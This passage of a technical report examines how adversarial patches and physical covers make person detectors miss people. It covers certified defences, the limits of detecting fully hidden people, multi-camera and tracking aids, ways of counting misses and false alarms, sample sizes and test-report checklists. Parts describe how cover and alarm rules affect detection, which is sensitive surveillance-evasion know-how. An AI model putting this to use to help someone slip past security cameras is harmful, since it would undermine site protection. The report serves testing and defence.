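These figures cover cars, animals and furniture as well as people. They are also lower bounds, because an attacker may not be able to hide an object that fails the check. Many objects are too small to pass, and Xiang and Mittal note that over 44% of those in COCO are smaller than the patch. Still, the figures are lowest when the patch is on the object, as it would be for a person carrying a board or wearing a printed shirt.

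A patch covering 1% of the image is small compared with a person near the camera. In an image of 640 by 640 pixels, it measures 64 by 64. If the person's box is 300 pixels tall and 123 wide, the patch fills 11% of the box, about the same share as the standard patch in digital tests. A patterned shirt and trousers cover far more, so the guarantee does not apply to them. The guarantee is also weaker when the pattern is split. With two patches of 0.5% each, ObjectSeeker's certified recall for patches on the object was 5.1%, in a test that checked only a sample of possible positions.

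Certified defences can also perform worse against known attacks. When Zheng and colleagues tested one type of patch on YOLOv3, AP was 69.16 with ObjectSeeker and 87.42 with the uncertified NutNet. Choosing between them means weighing NutNet's better results on known patches against ObjectSeeker's proof, which holds for any pattern but covers only some objects. ObjectSeeker also has to run the detector on all 120 masked pictures, although Xiang and colleagues reached 25 pictures a second on eight graphics processors. Newer work has not removed the restriction on patch size. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) mainly tests patches covering about 2% of the picture, on models that classify whole images instead of locating people.

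### When the picture contains no evidence

Both certified defences assume that enough of the object remains visible. Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that cover it completely, because then not even a human could detect it. This limit applies to every detector, not just current ones. For example, a large cardboard box in a yard may be empty or have someone crouching inside. If the camera records the same pixels either way, any detector must give the same answer, so it is wrong in one of the two cases.

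Adding randomness does not help. If the software reports a person with probability *p* when it receives this picture, it misses the hidden person with probability 1 − *p* and raises a false alarm for the empty box with probability *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1. The software can reach 100% recall on hidden people only by also reporting a person in every empty box.

In practice the pictures often differ slightly, because a shoe sticks out or the box bulges. Suppose 20% of pictures with a hidden person contain a visible clue, and the other 80% look exactly like pictures of an empty box. Even the best possible detector's recall can then exceed its false alarm rate by at most 20 percentage points. Better training can bring a detector closer to this limit but not past it.

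The limit does not apply to someone in a patterned shirt whose head, arms and legs are in plain view. People can see the wearer in the picture, so it contains enough evidence for detection. Better detectors could therefore reduce failures caused by patterns, but not those caused by complete covering.

A second camera helps when it can see past the cover, as when a board hides someone from the front but not from the side. *Enhanced Multi-View Pedestrian Detection Using Probabilistic Occupancy Volume*, a 2025 paper, belongs to a line of work that combines several views to locate pedestrians. If two cameras each lose sight of a person 20% of the time, and do so independently, both lose them only 4% of the time. In practice, both views are often blocked at once, for instance when shelves stand on both sides of an aisle. A closed box hides its occupant from every side, so the same argument applies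 to the whole set of pictures.

Earlier frames help if they show the person going behind the cover. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (2025) describes a tracker that lowers the expected probability of detecting a person when it estimates that something nearer the camera is hiding them. Suppose a tracker assigns a 90% probability to someone being behind a counter, and the detector then finds nobody in five frames. If the tracker uses a detection rate of 53% for every frame, roughly the average in a standard pedestrian dataset, that probability falls to 17%. If it uses a rate of 5% because the person is almost completely hidden, the probability falls only to 87%. These figures treat each frame as independent and ignore false detections.

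Such a tracker still has to detect the person before they are hidden and identify what is hiding them. If someone is already inside a box when recording begins, and the box never moves, every frame is consistent with an empty box. A longer video helps only if it captures something that would differ between an occupied box and an empty one.

Other sensors can separate cases that look identical to a camera. Radar can pass through thin cardboard, a pressure mat responds to weight, and a door contact may show that somebody came in. However, metal blocks radar, and a pressure mat covers only the floor beneath it. The argument holds for any combination of sensors, but someone hiding has to produce the same readings as an empty scene on all of them at once, which becomes harder with each different kind of sensor.

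A system with only one camera may be unable to tell a box with a person inside from an empty one. But if the box was not in the yard an hour ago, the software can still report it as a new object large enough to hide a person. An operator can then send someone to look, though every delivery will also cause a false alarm.

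## How to measure a failure and compare published numbers

To judge whether extra detections are worth the extra false alarms, a reader needs to know both the share of people the system misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Studies of occlusion seldom report the false alarm rate, and they count misses in such different ways that readers often cannot compare their percentages.

### Four ways to count a miss

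| Study | What counts as a failure | How the result appears |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | a person in a photograph gets no detection at a threshold of 0.4 | recall, the share of people still detected |
| *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes* | no person box has both a score and an IoU above 0.5 | ASR |
| Yan and colleagues, *VFACamou* | the detector does not find the person in a video frame | ASR at several thresholds |
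| Bagley and colleagues | no cut-off; a lower score means a stronger effect | mean of the highest score in each frame |

Suppose someone carries a board through ten frames and the detector draws one box in each. The next table groups the frames by the box's score and IoU and shows the result under each of the first three rules. For the first rule, the minimum IoU is assumed to be the usual 0.5. For *VFACamou*, the settings are those of its main digital tests, a score of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.1.

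| Frames | Score | IoU | Thys rule | *Single Set* rule | *VFACamou* rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.8 | found | found | found |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.3 | missed | missed | found |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.7 | found | missed | missed |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.6 | missed | missed | missed |
| **Share missed** | | | **60%** | **80%** | **40%** |

The same footage gives a miss rate of 40, 60 or 80%, depending on which of the first three methods is used. The fourth method gives a mean score of 0.53, which makes the detector seem adequate.

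The four frames with a score of 0.6 make the most difference. They have the same kind of badly fitting boxes seen in the graded benchmarks. These boxes fail a strict IoU rule but would still set off most alarm systems.

Yan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They applied a clothing pattern from the existing *Adversarial Texture* method to computer-generated people and ran Faster R-CNN on the images. The ASR was 8.12% with a minimum IoU of 0.01, 37.22% with 0.3 and 62.20% with 0.5. So in about half of the images, the detector reported a person in roughly the right place, but the box was too inaccurate to count at 0.5. For most of the other patterns in that comparison, the ASR barely changed with the minimum IoU. A few scored one or two points lower when the minimum was raised, which is impossible on a fixed set of images. The images probably varied between runs, so differences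 of one or two points between methods mean little.

Bagley and colleagues chose the mean score because they consider frame-by-frame success rates an unfair way to compare patches. A mean needs no threshold, but it can hide large differences. Ten frames that all score 0.53 have the same mean as five at 0.96 and five at 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds the person in every frame of the first set and in half of the second. The highest score in a frame may also belong to somebody without the pattern. This hardly matters in a laboratory with one cardboard cut-out, but on a street it would hide the pattern's effect.

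### Misses without a cover

Detectors miss some people even when nothing covers them. A report should therefore first give the miss rate without any cover, for the same people, places and distances. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether an attack success rate (ASR) of 30% comes from a cover that hides nearly a third of people or from a camera that already misses 28% of them.

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) gives both figures, although it tests road signs instead of people. In the version with 11 types of sign, Faster R-CNN missed or misnamed 20.2% of the signs without a patch and 50.5% with a patch 10 inches square. The ASR was 39.2%, counting only signs that the detector had found before the patch was added. Out of every 100 signs, the detector failed on about 20 without the patch, and the patch hid about 31 of the other 80. The same result can fairly be reported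 as a failure rate of about 50%, a rise of 30 percentage points, or an ASR of 39%.

An ASR also leaves out any target that the patch helps the detector find. An adversarially trained version of the detector DINO missed 6.1% of signs without a patch and 1.1% with the small one, for an ASR of 0.1%. The ASR alone doesn't show that the detector did worse on signs without a patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the patches in its training.

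*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) defines attack gain as the failure rate with the patch minus the rate without it. Subtracting the rates suits physical trials because nobody can repeat a walk exactly with and without a board, so testers can't match the frames one to one. Testers should calculate the gain separately for each distance. The pattern that Cheng and colleagues tested at eight distances had a gain of 98 points at 15 m but only 2 points at 50 m. Testers still need the blank-board control described earlier.

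### Setting the threshold by false alarms

A tester can make almost any detector look good or bad by moving the confidence threshold. Thys and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4, the point where a diagonal line across the precision-recall graph for uncovered photographs met the curve. Hingun and colleagues used the threshold that gave the best F-measure on a separate set of road-sign images. Both methods are reproducible, but neither is based on how many false alarms a camera's owner would accept in a week.

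Surveillance tests can start from that question. NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) describes a test of software that finds activities in video, such as someone opening a car door. Its main measure is the probability of missing an event at a specified rate of false alarms. The same approach works for people behind covers. The tester first agrees on a limit with the site's owner, say one false alarm a week. The tester then records ordinary video from the site, including possible causes of false alarms such as foxes, shadows and coats on hooks, and runs it through the whole system at several thresholds. Every later trial uses the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. The invented figures below show what might happen.

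| Threshold | False alarms in 8 weeks | Entries missed, no cover | Entries missed, blank board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96 | 0 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3 of 60 | 24 of 60 |

Only the threshold of 0.7 meets the limit, and at that setting the system misses 40% of the people behind boards. At 0.3 it misses 5% but raises 12 false alarms a week, and a seller could quote the 5% in a brochure without mentioning the false alarms.

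A threshold chosen on one recording tends to perform slightly better on that recording than on later video, so the tester should confirm the false-alarm rate on new video. NIST guidance on testing radiation detectors bases the length of a false-alarm test on the permitted rate and the required confidence. If false alarms occur at random, three weeks without one are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one a week. If three occur during the test, it has to last nearly eight weeks to support the same conclusion.

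When comparing two detectors, the tester should set each to the same false-alarm rate, not the same threshold, because a score of 0.5 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.5 from another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 tripled one detector's miss rate but increased another's by only five percentage points.

### From missed frames to missed alarms

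An owner cares about people who get in without an alarm, and a per-frame miss rate doesn't give that number. Suppose a detector misses a person in 90% of frames, the person is in view for 25 frames (one second of ordinary video), and a single detection raises an alarm. If each frame is an independent chance, the probability of an alarm is

1 − 0.9²⁵ = 0.93

so a detector that fails nine times out of ten still catches 93% of intruders. At the other extreme, the frames are perfectly correlated: the detector finds a given person in all 25 frames or in none. The probability of an alarm is then only 10%, and staying in view for longer doesn't raise it.

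Real video lies between these extremes. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. If the 25 frames behave like five independent ones, the probability of an alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. How alike the frames are depends largely on the person's route. In a physical test by Zheng and colleagues, with 540 frames of printed patches, defended detectors did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, with AP 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. A person stays in that range when walking straight at the camera but soon leaves it when crossing the yard and turning.

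Many systems ignore single detections to avoid false alarms. In these systems, scattered misses can do more harm than clustered ones. The next table gives the probability of an alarm within 25 independent frames when the detector misses a person in 90% or 20% of them.

| Rule for raising an alarm | 90% of frames missed | 20% of frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 93% | almost 100% |
| At least three detections | 46% | almost 100% |
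| Ten detections in a row | almost 0% | 41% |

With the last rule, a detector that finds the person in 80% of frames raises an alarm for fewer than half of the people who pass, because even an isolated miss resets the count. If the frames were perfectly correlated, the probability of an alarm would be 80% under any of these rules. A tracker that bridges short gaps can prevent much of this loss, provided it has already started a path. A pattern with a modest attack success rate (ASR) may therefore defeat one alarm system, while a pattern with a very high ASR fails against another that uses the same detector.

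The reliable way to find the rate of missed alarms is to count them. A person who stays in view for 300 frames counts once, and the system either reports that person or doesn't. The NIST plan scores activities this way, matching each real event to at most one reported event. Few studies of adversarial patterns do this. Dela Cruz and colleagues divide testing into five stages: digital images, short-range physical trials, trials with different distances and cameras, tests of persistence over time, and tests that combine visible and thermal cameras. They find that most papers cover only the early stages.

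### How many trials are enough

Suppose 59 people enter a yard and the system reports them all. If its true miss rate were 5%, the probability of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. For any test without a miss, the upper limit at this confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, which slightly overstates the limit when there are few trials.

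| Independent trials without a miss | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses less than 5% of the time takes 59 trials if it misses none, or 93 if it misses one. The same reasoning applies to a run of failures. All eight Marines reached DARPA's robot undetected, which shows with 95% confidence only that at least 69% of such attempts would succeed. Even that figure depends on counting eight people who used different tricks as repeats of one trial.

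Each of these trials has to be independent, and video frames are not. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes* gives its physical results to two decimal places without stating how many frames they come from. Every ASR in its main physical results is a multiple of 1/128. For example, 96.09% is 123/128 and 64.84% is 83/128. This suggests, though it does not prove, that the test used 128 frames, probably 64 of each actor. (The paper's abstract gives 96.06% for the first figure, which fits no such fraction and is probably a slip.)

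If those 128 frames were independent, an approximate 95% interval for the lowest ASR of the final set of clothes would be

0.648 ± 1.96 × √(0.648 × 0.352 / 128)

or about 57 to 73%. But the frames came from videos of two people turning round, so they contain much less information than 128 separate people would. The interval also answers a narrow question: how often the detector would miss these two actors, in these clothes, at this place.

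A claim about people in general depends on how much the miss rate varies between people, and a test of two people gives very little evidence about that. Suppose the detector missed one actor in 60% of frames and the other in 70%. The average is 65%, but the standard 95% interval for the average over all people is 65 plus or minus 64 points, which rules out almost nothing. With ten actors whose rates varied as much, the margin would be about 5 points. Filming the same two actors for longer would not help. They were also 22 to 28 years old and 178 to 188 cm tall, so the test provides no evidence about children or short adults.

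For these two actors, even this small sample shows that the drop from 123 missed frames to 7 with adversarial training is very unlikely to be due to chance in which frames the team extracted. A five-frame gap, such as 78.91% against 82.81%, could easily be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues' physical test is similarly limited, because its 540 frames cover 30 kinds of patch, an average of 18 each, spread over several distances, angles and light levels.

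### Large benchmarks

Hingun and colleagues argue that physical tests are usually too small for statistical conclusions, and differ too much in printers, light and distances to be compared. They provide real photographs of 14,651 road signs, with instructions for drawing any patch onto each sign at the correct angle and in the correct light. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, give similar reasons for a simulated benchmark that covers 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors. Such benchmarks let every team test under the same conditions. Zheng and colleagues found that tests of defences also lacked common conditions, with parameters, attacks and patch placement all varying.

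A large sample doesn't make up for unrealistic pictures. Hingun and colleagues repeated their test using a simpler method common in earlier work, placing one clean drawing of each type of sign on thousands of random backgrounds. The small patch then had an ASR of 73.1% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 39.2% on the real photographs. Lighting accounted for much of the difference. When the team stopped matching the patch's brightness and contrast to the scene, the ASR rose by 14 percentage points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on another detector.

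An average can also hide large errors that cancel out. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and took about 300 photographs of each from different positions. The patches were meant to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer. They succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs, while the usual method of warping a patch and pasting it into the picture predicted 51.72%. But for views from less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees to the side, the method predicted 59.85% and the real figure was 0.19%. The pasted patch stayed legible at angles where the real one did not. From the front, the method predicted too few successes, which brought its average closer to the real one.

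Yuan and Zhang's own method reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and fixes the patch to the object's surface. It predicted 0% for the steep close views and 45.96% overall. It was less accurate beyond 3 m, where it predicted 42.17% for head-on views but the real patches achieved 24.70%. They therefore treat a comparison with real photographs as a necessary first step and rely on the simulation only at the distances where the two agree. Their method also assumes a mostly static scene and a patch on a surface that doesn't bend, so it can't yet replace trials in which people walk, turn and fold their arms.

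### What a test report should state

Readers can judge a miss rate only if they know how it was measured. The table lists what a report on a person detector should include, with example entries for a test of a blank board.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Cover | grey board, 50 by 70 cm, upright against the chest |
| Occlusion level | about 36% (the torso), with the method of estimating it |
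| Distance | 5, 10 and 20 m, with separate results for each |
| Angle | facing the camera, at 45 degrees and side-on; height of the camera |
| Camera | make, lens, resolution, compression and light |
| Software | exact model version, input size, threshold, tracker and alarm rule |
| People | 20 adults, 150 to 195 cm tall, in their own clothes |
| Trials | 60 entries, three by each person, and the rule for counting a miss |
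| Controls | the same people and routes with no cover; for a patterned board, also a blank one of the same size |
| False alarms | three in eight weeks of ordinary video at the same threshold |

The model version matters because an update can change the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Each of the 20 people enters three times, so the 60 trials are not fully independent, and the tester should calculate the margin of error from the differences between people.

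Testers should also publish the score and IoU of the best person box in every frame, along with the time and an anonymous number for the person. Anyone with a different threshold or alarm rule can then work out what their own system would have done with the same footage.
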